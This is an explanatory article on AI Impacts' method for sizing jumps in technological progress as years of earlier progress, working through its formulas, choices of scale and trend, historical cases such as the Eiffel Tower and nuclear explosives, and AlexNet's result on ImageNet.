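# Measuring jumps in AI progress as years of earlier progress

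## What the measure is and why it was made

The size of a jump in technological progress can be measured in years, by working out how long the gain over the last record would have taken at the earlier rate and subtracting the time it actually took. The research group AI Impacts developed this measure while studying whether artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to advance abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains the measure with an invented example. A metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new record reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

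The subtraction matters most in a field that has made little recent progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that if a metric stands still for a hundred years and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the jump is zero. The group's earlier definition was looser. When AI Impacts (2015) offered rewards for examples of abrupt progress, it gave the unit as "number of years worth of progress at past rates", which would be 100 in the example rather than 95. The difference hardly matters for jumps of thousands of years, but it can determine whether a jump of about ten years is worth reporting.

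### Why years

Different fields measure progress in unrelated units. Chess programs have an Elo rating, a score for playing strength in which a given gap between two players predicts the same result at any level. A player 200 points ahead can expect about three quarters of the available points, whether both are beginners or masters. For image recognition, researchers long used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a yearly contest, and compared systems by top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a system's five guesses. Buildings are measured by height in metres. These units have no common scale, so 100 Elo points can't sensibly be compared with 10 percentage points of error.

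Dividing each gain by the yearly rate of its own trend converts it to years of progress, so gains measured in different units can be compared. AI Impacts calculated that the Burj Khalifa in Dubai was a 90-year jump in the height of the tallest building. A visible step in the ratings of chess programs in 2007 was a bit over five years of progress, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad range of human abilities).

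A drawback of the common unit is that a modest gain counts for many years wherever earlier progress was slow. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, 62.5 metres high, is a jump of more than a thousand years largely because record heights had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres. The Burj Khalifa added about 320 metres to the record for buildings but scores far lower. A figure in years describes how surprising a record was to someone watching the trend, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone gained.

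### The dispute behind the project

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, debated on a blog how AI would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected it to arrive gradually, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with one invention building on another over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might become vastly more capable in a very short time, a scenario nicknamed "foom". They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as a book.

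AI Impacts had early ties to this argument. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014, and it was based at MIRI, according to AI Impacts' account of its mission. Christiano later defended the gradual view against Yudkowsky. Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* that some of the early money came from Elon Musk, through grants from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

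The project on jumps began in early 2015, and Grace (2015) made the case for it in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*. Some people expected a massive leap in AI because software seems open to sudden insights, new algorithms can be used without building factories, intelligence might rest on a few simple ingredients, and AI might speed up its own development. Grace wanted to settle the question early mainly because the answer affects forecasting. Forecasters can extrapolate from how fast AI systems improve or how fast automation replaces workers, but these indicators are much less useful if AI reaches human level abruptly than if it gets there by a continuation of existing processes. AI Impacts added that an abrupt arrival would be more likely to shift power on a large scale, to come sooner than predicted and to be dangerous.

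The group then spent most of its effort on ships, bridges, explosives and cotton gins. It wanted to find out how often technologies in general make big jumps, use that base rate as the starting expectation for AI, and adjust it for whatever is special about AI. In an interview with Filan (2021), *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace gave two further reasons, which were that there is a lot more history outside AI than in it and that she had trained in human ecology and philosophy rather than machine learning. She also said the work bears on whether AI's ability to contribute to AI research would appear suddenly or build up gradually, and much less on how fast things would go once that ability was strong.

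Nuclear weapons were the project's most prominent example from the start. The project measured the jump in the power of explosives, which is easy to confuse with the nuclear analogy Yudkowsky had already used for rapid progress in AI. As Grace (2015) explained in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, his analogy instead concerns the moment when a single pile of fissile material goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive.

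The work went on for years, and its methods varied from case to case until the group tried to make them consistent in 2019. The estimates changed considerably for high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at unusually warm temperatures. Grace first estimated that their arrival brought about 150 years of progress in one jump. In an interview with Davey (2017), in *Using History to Chart the Future of AI*, she said close to 100. The later accounting splits the advance into several records, the largest of which was a jump of 140 years in 1987. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes the results of the finished investigation, whose primary authors were Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. The results include ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress.

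Only two of the trends, image recognition and chess, concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. AI Impacts ended up closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's. It was not convinced by any of the arguments it had seen for a large jump near AGI, but it described the question as open.

### Records, trends and labels

A metric is any quantity that people can track over time, such as the longest bridge span or the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems). A record is the best value of a metric known to have been reached by a given date. If sources put a value for 1909 between 10 and 12, AI Impacts therefore enters 10, and if they show only that an advance happened between 2010 and 2015, it dates the advance to 2015.

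The trend is the series of records before the jump. A researcher calculates the earlier rate, the average progress per year, over a part of the trend called the trend window. The scale is the form in which the researcher expresses performance. For example, the researcher can use an error rate itself, its logarithm or its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate). Steps that are equal on one of these scales are unequal on another.

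Whether an invention counts as a jump depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons were a jump of roughly 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts could not establish that they made explosions any cheaper. The metric also needs a history of earlier progress for comparison. When a new factory makes its first scooter, the number of scooters it has made goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress on this measure. AI Impacts therefore treats such cases separately.

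The group calls a jump of at least ten years of earlier progress a discontinuity. Discontinuities under 100 years are moderate, and those of 100 years or more are large. These thresholds are round numbers useful for sorting, and a technology doesn't change in any special way at the ten-year mark.

A discontinuity is also labelled "robust" if a researcher, in this case Grace, judges it to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. Grace required a larger jump where the earlier data were noisy, short or sparse, so a large jump does not always qualify. She did not count argon flashes, a very bright light source from 1943, as robust, although they were roughly 1,000 years ahead of the trend in light intensity. She did count the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that took the airspeed record in 1956, although it was only 19 years ahead.

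### Jumps and changes of pace

A jump happens once, while a change of pace is a lasting change in the yearly rate of progress. A change of pace can move a metric further than a jump does without ever counting as a jump.

The metric again starts at 600 and rises by 2 units a year. In one case, it leaps to 800 in the fifth year and then goes back to rising by 2 units a year. In another, it never leaps but starts to rise by 10 units a year, setting a new record every year. Each record then brings five years' worth of the old progress in one year, which is a jump of four years, or less once the earlier rate includes the newer records. No jump comes near the ten-year mark. Yet after twenty years the steadily rising metric has also reached 800, eighty years ahead of the old trend, and in the twenty-fourth year it overtakes the metric that leapt.

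Sparse data can make smooth growth look like a jump. If someone had measured the steadily rising metric only every five years, the first new record would have shown a gain of 50 units, or 25 years of progress in 5 years. That would count as a jump of 20 years, a moderate discontinuity. Grace conceded to Filan that the definition is "kind of vague" on this point, because it does not settle what counts as progress "in one go".

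In the historical cases, jumps often coincide with a sharp change in the pace of progress. The superconductor of 1987 was a jump equal to 140 years of earlier progress, and around the same time the record temperature began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. With the Fairey Delta 2, yearly growth in the airspeed record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Grace counted fifteen trends that had sharply changed pace, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If that pattern is real, a jump is a warning of more fast progress. She called the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

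### Three choices behind every figure

The number of years a jump represents depends on the scale, the trend and which earlier systems count. Reasonable people can choose differently on all three, so nobody can read the number straight off a graph.

The choice of scale can greatly change the result. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 times the strength of TNT by weight, and early nuclear weapons then reached around 4,500 times. That is two doublings in a thousand years followed by about eleven at once, or some 5,600 years of progress on these rounded figures. If we instead count plain multiples of TNT, explosives gained 1.5 in a thousand years and then about 4,500 at once, which is about three million years of progress. Grace used doublings, which give the more cautious figure.

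Land speed records show how the choice of trend line affects the size of the jumps found. Around the time of the first jet-propelled vehicles, the yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it compared the records with a single straight line through all of them. It found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it used several shorter straight lines instead.

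The size of a jump depends on which earlier systems it is compared with. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the fastest liners, and it was a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. The comparison is with ships because earlier aeroplanes lacked the range for a fast crossing, although they had been getting faster since 1903. Grace calculated that, with enough range, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would have been about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a discontinuity, because its top speed was about 30 miles per hour and liners averaged that by 1909. Instead, the transatlantic record gained sixteen years of aircraft improvement all at once. Compared with the speeds of other aeroplanes, the 1919 flight might not have been a jump at all.

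## Calculating the size of a jump

A researcher gets from a list of records to the size of a jump in six steps.

1. Collect the records for one metric, with their dates.
2. Choose a scale on which the earlier records lie close to a straight line.
3. Choose the trend window.
4. Divide the progress between the first and last records in the window by the years between them. The result is the earlier rate.
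5. Divide the new record's gain over the last one by the earlier rate, which converts the gain into years.
6. Subtract the years that passed between the last record and the new one.

The scale and the window are matters of judgement. Once a researcher has settled them, only arithmetic remains.

### The formula

Let g be the function that puts performance on the chosen scale. The earlier rate r is

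r = (g(last) − g(first)) / (years from first to last)

and the size of the jump is

jump size = (g(new) − g(last)) / r − (years from last to new)

The units of the metric cancel, so a tower's jump is the same in feet as in metres. If a metric falls as technology improves, as an error rate does, the gain and the rate are both negative, so their ratio is still a positive number of years. The jump size itself can be negative, which means the record came later than the trend implied.

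On a linear trend, a metric gains the same amount every year. Its values already lie on a straight line, so g leaves them unchanged. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the Elo ratings of chess programs this way. With W for the length of the trend window in years and E for the years elapsed since the last record, the formula becomes

jump size = W × (new − last) / (last − first) − E

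On an exponential trend, a metric grows by the same factor every year. If that factor is k, the value after t years is the first value times k to the power t. The logarithm of this is log(first) + t × log(k), which rises by the same amount every year, so the logarithm is the scale on which the trend is straight. Since the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, the formula becomes

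jump size = W × log(new / last) / log(last / first) − E

Any base gives the same answer. Base two is the easiest to follow because it counts doublings.

Suppose a metric rises from 100 to 200 in ten years, and a record of 800 arrives two years later. On a linear trend, the earlier rate is 10 units a year. The gain of 600 units equals 60 years of progress at that rate, and subtracting the two years that passed leaves a jump of 58 years. On an exponential trend, the metric doubled once in ten years. Going from 200 to 800 takes two more doublings, or 20 years, so the jump is 18 years. Both jumps are over ten years, so the record counts as a moderate discontinuity either way, but the linear figure is more than three times the exponential one.

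For a rising metric and a fixed window, the exponential figure is never larger than the linear one. In the example, the first hundred units doubled the metric, but the next hundred would have increased it by only half, so under the exponential calculation the same number of units is worth fewer years when the metric is higher. For a falling metric, the exponential figure is the larger one.

Researchers at AI Impacts assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. They generally called it linear if it did not curve upward, and leaned towards exponential when they could not tell. Leaning towards exponential kept the jumps small for rising metrics, which most of theirs were.

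The published figures can be checked by hand. The record temperature for superconductivity rose from 4.15 kelvin in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. The material discovered in 1987 worked at 93 kelvin. Its gain of 58 kelvin equaled about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate but took one year, which gives the 140-year jump that AI Impacts reports. Explosives improved from 0.5 times the strength of TNT by weight around the year 800 to 1.85 times in 1942, doubling about every 605 years. The first nuclear weapons, at 4,500 times, were 11.2 doublings further on. That comes to about 6,800 years, the source of the "roughly 7,000" usually quoted. Because the trend is so slow, rounding the same history to two doublings in a thousand years lowers the answer by more than a millennium, to about 5,600 years.

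### AI Impacts' rules

AI Impacts' researchers found some of their data already collected in one place and gathered the rest from secondary sources. They searched most thoroughly around the dates of possible jumps. A record missing just before an apparent jump may be the whole reason it looks like one, whereas a gap between two nearly equal records changes little. Two improvements in cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like more than a thousand years of progress at once, and AI Impacts thinks its ignorance of earlier machines could easily explain both. It also warns that its data probably contain many minor errors, because it often found and corrected such errors.

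The researchers enter an uncertain record at the value they are confident of and at the latest possible date. This makes the jump smaller when the uncertain record is the new one, but can make it larger when it is the record before. If the 200 in the invented series might really have been 240, entering 240 would raise the earlier rate to 14 units a year and cut the linear jump from 58 years to 38. If the metric might have reached 200 in year 5 instead of year 10, entering year 5 would double the earlier rate, lengthen the wait for the next record to seven years and cut the jump to 23 years. AI Impacts was aware of the problem with values, and said it might note a likely higher value where this affected the next record.

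Some records are too uncertain to assess. The Bent Pyramid in Egypt appears to be a 12-year jump in the height of structures, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* ignores it because sources disagree by several years about when it was built. That much uncertainty makes a 12-year jump unreliable, though it would matter little for a jump of a thousand years.

Assessing a record also requires at least two earlier ones, because one is not enough to calculate a rate of progress. Records that can't be assessed for this reason, or because their predecessors are probably missing, still help to establish the trend for later ones. AI Impacts made an exception where it could put a limit on the rate in another way. For the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, it had a long history only of the Royal Navy's largest warships, not of the world's largest ships. But the record for all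 ships can never be below the record for warships, and three years before the *Great Eastern* it was only about 4% higher, so it cannot have been rising much faster. A slower rate would make the jump larger, so the figure calculated from warships, around 400 years on an exponential trend, is close to a minimum.

The earlier rate is calculated from only the first and last records in the window. AI Impacts considered this good enough because a researcher had already looked at all the records and chosen a stretch with a steady trend. However, an error in either record directly affects the rate. If the 100 in the invented series should have been 120, the rate falls to 8 units a year and the jump grows from 58 years to 73. A line of best fit through many records would reduce the effect of such an error.

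There is a statistical argument for the simpler method, which Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested in *How predictable is technological progress?* on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they picked a past year, forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Each forecast started from the logarithm of the latest cost and added the average yearly change in that logarithm for every year ahead. That average is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel. Their method therefore needs only two points to calculate the rate, like AI Impacts' method.

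The two calculations are the same. Farmer and Lafond's forecast of g on the date of a new record is g(last) + r × E, so the forecast error is g(new) − g(last) − r × E. Dividing that error by r gives the size of the jump in years, which is the time the trend would need to make up the error.

The calculation starts from the latest value because Farmer and Lafond found that doing so gave more accurate forecasts of costs, on average, than using a fitted line, especially over short periods. They assume that costs follow a random walk with drift, in which each year brings the average change plus a random surprise, and the effect of the surprise lasts. A lucky breakthrough this year therefore lowers costs in every later year. Using a fitted line means assuming that the effect of each surprise disappears and costs return to the line. Years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another,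 which a simple random walk doesn't capture, but allowing for this improved the forecasts by only a few percent. Their data were yearly costs, which can go up as well as down, so the result applies to records only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable because people seldom forget how to build a better machine.

### Progress that arrives late

The last step subtracts the elapsed years because a metric that catches up after a stall has only returned to its old trend. If the record of 800 in the invented series had come fifty years after the value of 200 instead of two, the linear jump would be 10 years, not 58.

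Subtracting the elapsed years can remove most of a jump, as it does for the Washington Monument. Lincoln Cathedral in England set a height record of 160 metres in 1311, and the monument passed it in 1884 at 169.3 metres. AI Impacts' list starts with a 5-metre structure in 10,000 BC, so record heights had risen by an average of 1.37 centimetres a year up to the cathedral. At that rate, the extra 9.3 metres equal 679 years of progress, and 573 years had passed between the two records. The remaining 106 years still count as a large discontinuity, which seems generous for a 6% improvement.

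### Measuring from a fitted line

An analyst can instead fit a line through the earlier records, extend it to the date of the new one and ask how many years ahead of the line the new record is. The formula is

distance = (g(new) − line at the new date) / slope of the line

If the slope of the fitted line equals the earlier rate, the two measures differ by the number of years the last record was ahead of or behind the line.

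If a metric stands at 60, 220, 340, 420 and 460 in years 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, its line of best fit rises by 10 units a year, which is also the average rate from the first record to the last. The line reaches 500 in year 40, so the record of 460 is four years behind it. A record of 600 then arrives in year 42. Measured from the previous record, the gain is 140 units, or 14 years of progress at the earlier rate. Two years have passed, so the jump is 12 years. Measured from the line, which has reached 520 by year 42, the jump is only 8 years. The new record therefore meets the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity only when measured from the previous record.

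The difference between measuring from the previous record and measuring from the trend line is largest after a jump. In AI Impacts' example, a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, a jump of 95 years. If it reaches 802 a year later, it has made one year of progress at the old rate in one year, so the jump from the previous record is zero. But the old trend line, extended to the same date, reaches only 612, so the new record is 95 years ahead of it. If an analyst keeps the old line, every later record will seem to repeat the original jump. Refitting the line to include the new records reduces this problem, but a single high point pulls a fitted line only part of the way towards it.

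The fitted line is better than AI Impacts' method at detecting gradual acceleration. If each of five successive records gains three years on the trend, none is a ten-year jump, but the last is fifteen years ahead of the original line. AI Impacts' method would report no jump, which is correct if the question is about single events.

Demographers face the same choice when they forecast death rates. The widely used Lee-Carter model originally started its forecasts from the fitted value for the last year rather than the observed one. According to *Compositional data analysis for modelling and forecasting mortality using the α-transformation* (2025), this can leave a gap between the last observation and the first forecast, and later work found that closing the gap made short-term forecasts more accurate. But when forecasts start from the observed rates, any irregularities in those rates persist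 in the projections, according to *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015), which suggests smoothing the rates over age if necessary.

The span of a record-setting bridge is known almost exactly and the bridge stays up, so there is little reason to measure the next jump from a fitted line instead of from the record itself. A test score may include luck, and the highest of many scores probably does. If the last record was too high by chance, a jump measured from it will look too small. A fitted line is better in that case because it averages the luck over many results.

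Both methods are used for current AI systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, about seven months ahead of a fitted line for cyber skills. *Over eight months of progress in two* starts from Anthropic's previous model and finds that a gain in general capability that used to take about six months took two. Subtracting the elapsed time gives a jump of about four months. The difference between the two papers' figures isn't meaningful, because they measure different capabilities from different starting points.

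### When earlier progress was close to zero

Since the formula divides by the earlier rate, the result grows without limit as that rate approaches zero. Keep the gain of 600 units in two years from the invented series and change only the rate before it:

| Earlier rate (units a year) | Jump size (years) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 58 |
| 1 | 598 |
| 0.1 | 5,998 |
| 0.01 | 59,998 |

The formula gives no answer when the rate is zero. The new record is the same in every row. The uncertainty also grows as the rate falls. If the true rate could be half a unit higher or lower than the estimate, an estimated rate of 10 gives a jump of 55 to 61 years, but an estimated rate of 1 gives a jump of 398 to 1,198 years.

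The Eiffel Tower is the clearest real example. It opened in 1889 at 300 metres, five years after the Washington Monument and 131 metres taller. Between 10,000 BC and 1884, the height of the tallest structure ever built had grown by an average of 1.38 centimetres a year. At that rate, the extra 131 metres would have taken about 9,450 years, which AI Impacts rounds to a jump of ten thousand years.

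AI Impacts also kept a list of the tallest freestanding structure still standing at each date. Old church spires had burned or collapsed without replacement, so in 1874 the tallest was the church of St Nikolai in Hamburg, at only 147.3 metres. Over the next ten years, the record rose by 22 metres to the height of the Washington Monument. At that rate of 2.2 metres a year, the tower's gain is worth 59 years, and the jump is 54 years. The tower and the monument are the same as before, but the jump is more than 170 times smaller because the earlier rate is calculated from a different stretch of records.

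The result for Rouen Cathedral is even stranger. It became the tallest standing structure in 1876, beating St Nikolai by less than 4 metres. For that date, AI Impacts still measured the earlier rate from 10,000 BC, which gave 1.2 centimetres a year, so the cathedral counts as a jump of 307 years. In the same list, the Eiffel Tower beat the previous record by 131 metres thirteen years later, but counts as a jump of 54 years.

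Grace judged the tower's 54-year jump robust, but not its ten-thousand-year jump or the cathedral's 307-year jump, because there had been so little recent progress to compare the last two with. Readers can't tell this from the number of years alone, so anyone who publishes such a figure should also give the size of the gain and the earlier rate of progress.

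## Choosing the performance scale: AlexNet on ImageNet

AlexNet, the program that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was a jump of about three, four or six years, depending on the scale. AI Impacts calculated all three figures from the same three error rates, so the figures differ only because of the scale.

In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 categories. The organisers tested the programs on at least 100,000 other photographs. Because a photograph could show several objects but had only one label, the organisers allowed five guesses per photograph and did not penalise a program for naming an unlabelled object.

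*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the competition, lists the winning top-5 errors as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The first two winners trained a fairly simple classifier on visual features that researchers had designed by hand. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, and it learned its features directly from the pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it under the team name SuperVision. They reported on ImageNet's official results page that it had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and took about a week to train on two graphics processors. The runner-up still used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

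### Three scales, three results

Because the three winning results are one year apart, the formula for the size of a jump reduces to dividing the second year's gain by the first year's and subtracting one. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies this formula to the error rate, its logarithm and its reciprocal.

- **Raw error.** The error fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. The second gain is 3.9 times the first, so the jump is 2.9 years.
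- **Logarithm of the error (base two).** The logarithm fell by 0.128 and then by 0.654, which is 5.1 times as much. The jump is 4.1 years.
- **Reciprocal of the error.** This is the average number of photographs per mistake. It rose from 3.55 to 3.88 and then to 6.10, so the gains are 0.33 and 2.22. The second is 6.7 times the first, and the jump is 5.7 years.

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years, all well short of the ten-year threshold.

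The results differ because the scales weight percentage points differently. On the raw scale, every point counts the same. On the other two, a point counts more when the error is already lower. Each point that AlexNet gained therefore counted about 1.3 times as much as a point gained the year before on the logarithmic scale, and about 1.7 times as much on the reciprocal scale.

### Why raw error is the least plausible scale

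AI Impacts doubted that raw error would fall by the same amount every year. It expected going from 50% to 49% to be easier than going from 2% to 1%, although both remove one percentage point. The second step is much larger on a logarithmic or reciprocal scale.

Extending the old trend shows the same problem. At 2.4 percentage points a year, the error would have fallen from 25.8% in the 2011 contest to zero in about eleven years and then become negative. On a logarithmic scale, the trend means 8.5% fewer mistakes every year, which halves the error about every eight years but never brings it to zero. On a reciprocal scale, the error also never reaches zero, and the first halving takes about twelve years and the next takes twice as long.

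AI Impacts' argument therefore counts against raw error but does not decide between the logarithmic and reciprocal scales. The reciprocal requires the stronger assumption that even a fixed proportional improvement takes longer as the error falls. The two earlier results can't show which scale is right, because any two points lie on a straight line on every scale. AI Impacts called the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". In unclear cases it usually preferred an exponential trend, which corresponds to the logarithmic scale and a jump of four years.

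Later data give the logarithmic scale some support. In *More on progress in image recognition*, the blogger srconstantin (2017) withdrew an earlier conclusion that progress in image recognition was slowing down. That conclusion was based on percentage accuracy, which has to level off near 100% however fast the remaining errors disappear. When srconstantin plotted the negative logarithm of the error instead, progress looked like a straight line on ImageNet and on some of the six other image datasets. However, most of those results came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, so progress on this scale may not have been steady before AlexNet.

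### One year of earlier progress

The earlier rate comes from a single interval, between 2010 and 2011, which is a more serious weakness than the choice of scale. AlexNet had only two earlier records, the minimum needed to calculate a rate. The table shows how large the jump would be for different winning error rates in 2011, with the 2010 and 2012 error rates unchanged. Only the row for 25.8% corresponds to AI Impacts' results.

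| Winning error in 2011 | Jump on raw error (years) | Jump on logarithm (years) | Jump on reciprocal (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 26.8% | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| 27.8% | 27.5 | 35.9 | 48.0 |

If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, the jump would have roughly doubled on every scale, and AlexNet would have counted as a discontinuity on the reciprocal scale. If it had been two points higher, AlexNet would have counted as a discontinuity on all three. A worse 2011 result increases the jump because it both lowers the earlier rate of progress and makes AlexNet's gain larger. A better 2011 result changes the jump much less.

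Measurement error was probably less than one percentage point. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from the choice of test photographs by repeatedly drawing random samples from them. For error rates near 26% in 2012, the 99.9% confidence interval extended about half a point either way. The 2011 test had the same number of photographs.

The larger uncertainty is whether one year's progress was typical. Only four teams entered in 2011, and the winner, from Xerox Research Centre Europe, had been the runner-up in 2010 with an error of 33.6%. If that team had not entered in 2011, the best result that year would have been 31.0%, worse than the 2010 winner. The record would still have been 28.2% when AlexNet arrived, and with no earlier improvement to give a yearly rate, AlexNet's jump could not have been converted into years of progress.

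The organisers also changed the test. In 2011 they replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories, partly to remove scenes such as "New Zealand beach" in which no single object could easily be located, and in 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues considered the years comparable because the number of categories and the amount of training data had stayed about the same. That seems reasonable for the comparison they were making, a fall from 28.2% to 6.7% over five contests, but less so for the 2.4-point difference between two contests on which the whole calculation of AlexNet's jump depends. If the new categories made the 2011 test easier, part of the earlier progress was not real and the jump should be larger.

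An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had started in 2005, but it covered only 20 kinds of object, so its results can't simply extend the ImageNet series backwards.

### The entry with extra training data

Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3% rather than 16.4%. Both figures are correct, because the Toronto team submitted two entries. According to the official ImageNet results, the 16.4% entry used only the training data the organisers supplied, while the 15.3% entry also used data from ImageNet's much larger general release of autumn 2011.

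If we use the 15.3% error that AlexNet reached with extra data, the jump becomes 3.4 years on raw error, 4.9 on the logarithm and 7.1 on the reciprocal. The extra data therefore add between 0.5 and 1.5 years, and the jump stays below ten years on every scale.

The smaller jump is the better estimate of progress in methods, since the winning entries of 2010 and 2011 used only the supplied data. Someone interested in the best image recognition available, however achieved, could reasonably prefer 15.3%, but would then need to know how well the earlier programs could have done with more data. AI Impacts used 16.4% to calculate the size of the jump, while its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) used 15.3%.

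### Changing units and bending the scale

Changing the units doesn't change the size of a jump in years. AlexNet's jump is 2.9 years whether error is measured as a percentage, a fraction or the number of mistakes per thousand photographs. Accuracy, which is 100% minus the error, also gives 2.9 years, because the 100% cancels when the analyst subtracts one result from another and the minus sign cancels in the division.

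Nonlinear transformations, such as a logarithm, a reciprocal or a square, stretch some parts of the scale more than others, which changes the ratio between the new gain and the old ones. Accuracy and error give the same jump on the raw scale, but the logarithm of AlexNet's error gives a jump of 4.1 years, while the logarithm of its accuracy gives 2.6. Using the logarithm of error treats every cut in mistakes by a given fraction as equal progress, while using the logarithm of accuracy treats every increase in correct answers by a given fraction as equal progress.

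Two scales can rank systems in the same order and still give different jumps in years, because a jump also depends on the distances between results. The contest's organisers tried two alternatives to top-5 error. One counted only a program's first guess, and the other treated confusing two breeds of dog as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a ship. Both ranked the entries in the same order as top-5 error, so the organisers kept top-5 error, the simplest of the three. Matching rankings were a good reason to use it for choosing a winner, but they don't show that the three measures would give the same jump in years.

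An analyst free to choose any scale that keeps the three winning results in order could make AlexNet's jump any number of years greater than minus one. The choice of scale therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the size of the jump it produces. The best evidence would be a long series of earlier results that lie close to a straight line on one scale but not on the others. If the series is short, an analyst can only argue from how the task works, as AI Impacts did, and publish the results on several plausible scales.

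### Floors and ceilings

Error can't fall below 0% and accuracy can't rise above 100%, so percentage scales limit how large a jump can be. On raw error in 2012, a perfect program would have gained 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves 9.75 years, too few for any program to have been a discontinuity on this scale, so it is hardly informative that AlexNet was not one.

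The logarithmic and reciprocal scales have the opposite problem. Zero error is infinitely far away on both, so a perfect score would count as a jump of infinitely many years. Very small differences near zero error can also look like a lot of progress. On the logarithmic scale, going from 0.2% to 0.1% counts as much as going from 20% to 10%, although the first step may depend on a few unusual photographs.

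The floor is usually above zero because some of the official answers are wrong. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found 5 incorrect labels, or about 0.3%. Even a program that recognised every object would probably be marked wrong on those photographs. If the error falls from 0.6% to 0.4%, it has fallen by a third, but the part above a floor of 0.3% has fallen by two thirds. An analyst can subtract the floor before taking the logarithm. This makes almost no difference to AlexNet, whose jump is still 4.1 years, but when the error is close to the floor, a small mistake in estimating the floor changes the answer a lot.

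The other end of the scale has a similar limit, because guessing earns some points. Five random guesses among 1,000 categories include the right one 0.5% of the time, so a program with no ability has an error of 99.5%. The effect of guessing is negligible on ImageNet, but on a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25%. Going from 25% to 30% on such a test is the beginning of real ability, but on a scale that starts at zero, it looks like a small improvement to a program that already worked.

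### Log-odds and Elo ratings

Log-odds are a common way to deal with limits at both ends. The odds of a correct answer are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The log-odds scale stretches out the regions near 0% and 100% and has no limit in either direction. It gives the same jump for accuracy and error, because exchanging them only reverses the sign. When the error is small, nearly all answers are correct, so the log-odds almost equal the negative logarithm of the error.

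The odds of a correct answer in the contest were 2.55 to 1 in 2010, 2.88 to 1 in 2011 and 5.10 to 1 for AlexNet in 2012. They rose by 13% in the first year and 77% in the second, which makes the jump 3.7 years. This is between the results for raw error and the logarithm of error.

A straight trend in log-odds means that the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor every year. This would happen, for example, if all the photographs were equally hard, each step in a program's skill multiplied its odds of success by a fixed amount, and skill grew steadily. But real photographs vary in difficulty. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry from 2012 to 2014 achieved in each category, and found perfect accuracy in 121 categories but only 59% in the hardest. On a mixed test like this, programs may solve the easy photographs early and then move slowly through the hard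 ones, so the log-odds of the overall score need not rise steadily even if skill does.

Elo ratings use the same mathematics, with an opponent in place of the test. The standard formula for the share of points that a player can expect is

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's lead in rating. Solving for D gives

D = 400 × log10(expected share / (1 − expected share))

so a difference in Elo is 400 times the log-odds of scoring, with logarithms to base ten. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. srconstantin pointed out this resemblance between Elo and the logarithm of the error, and noted that progress in chess and Go looked roughly straight in Elo.

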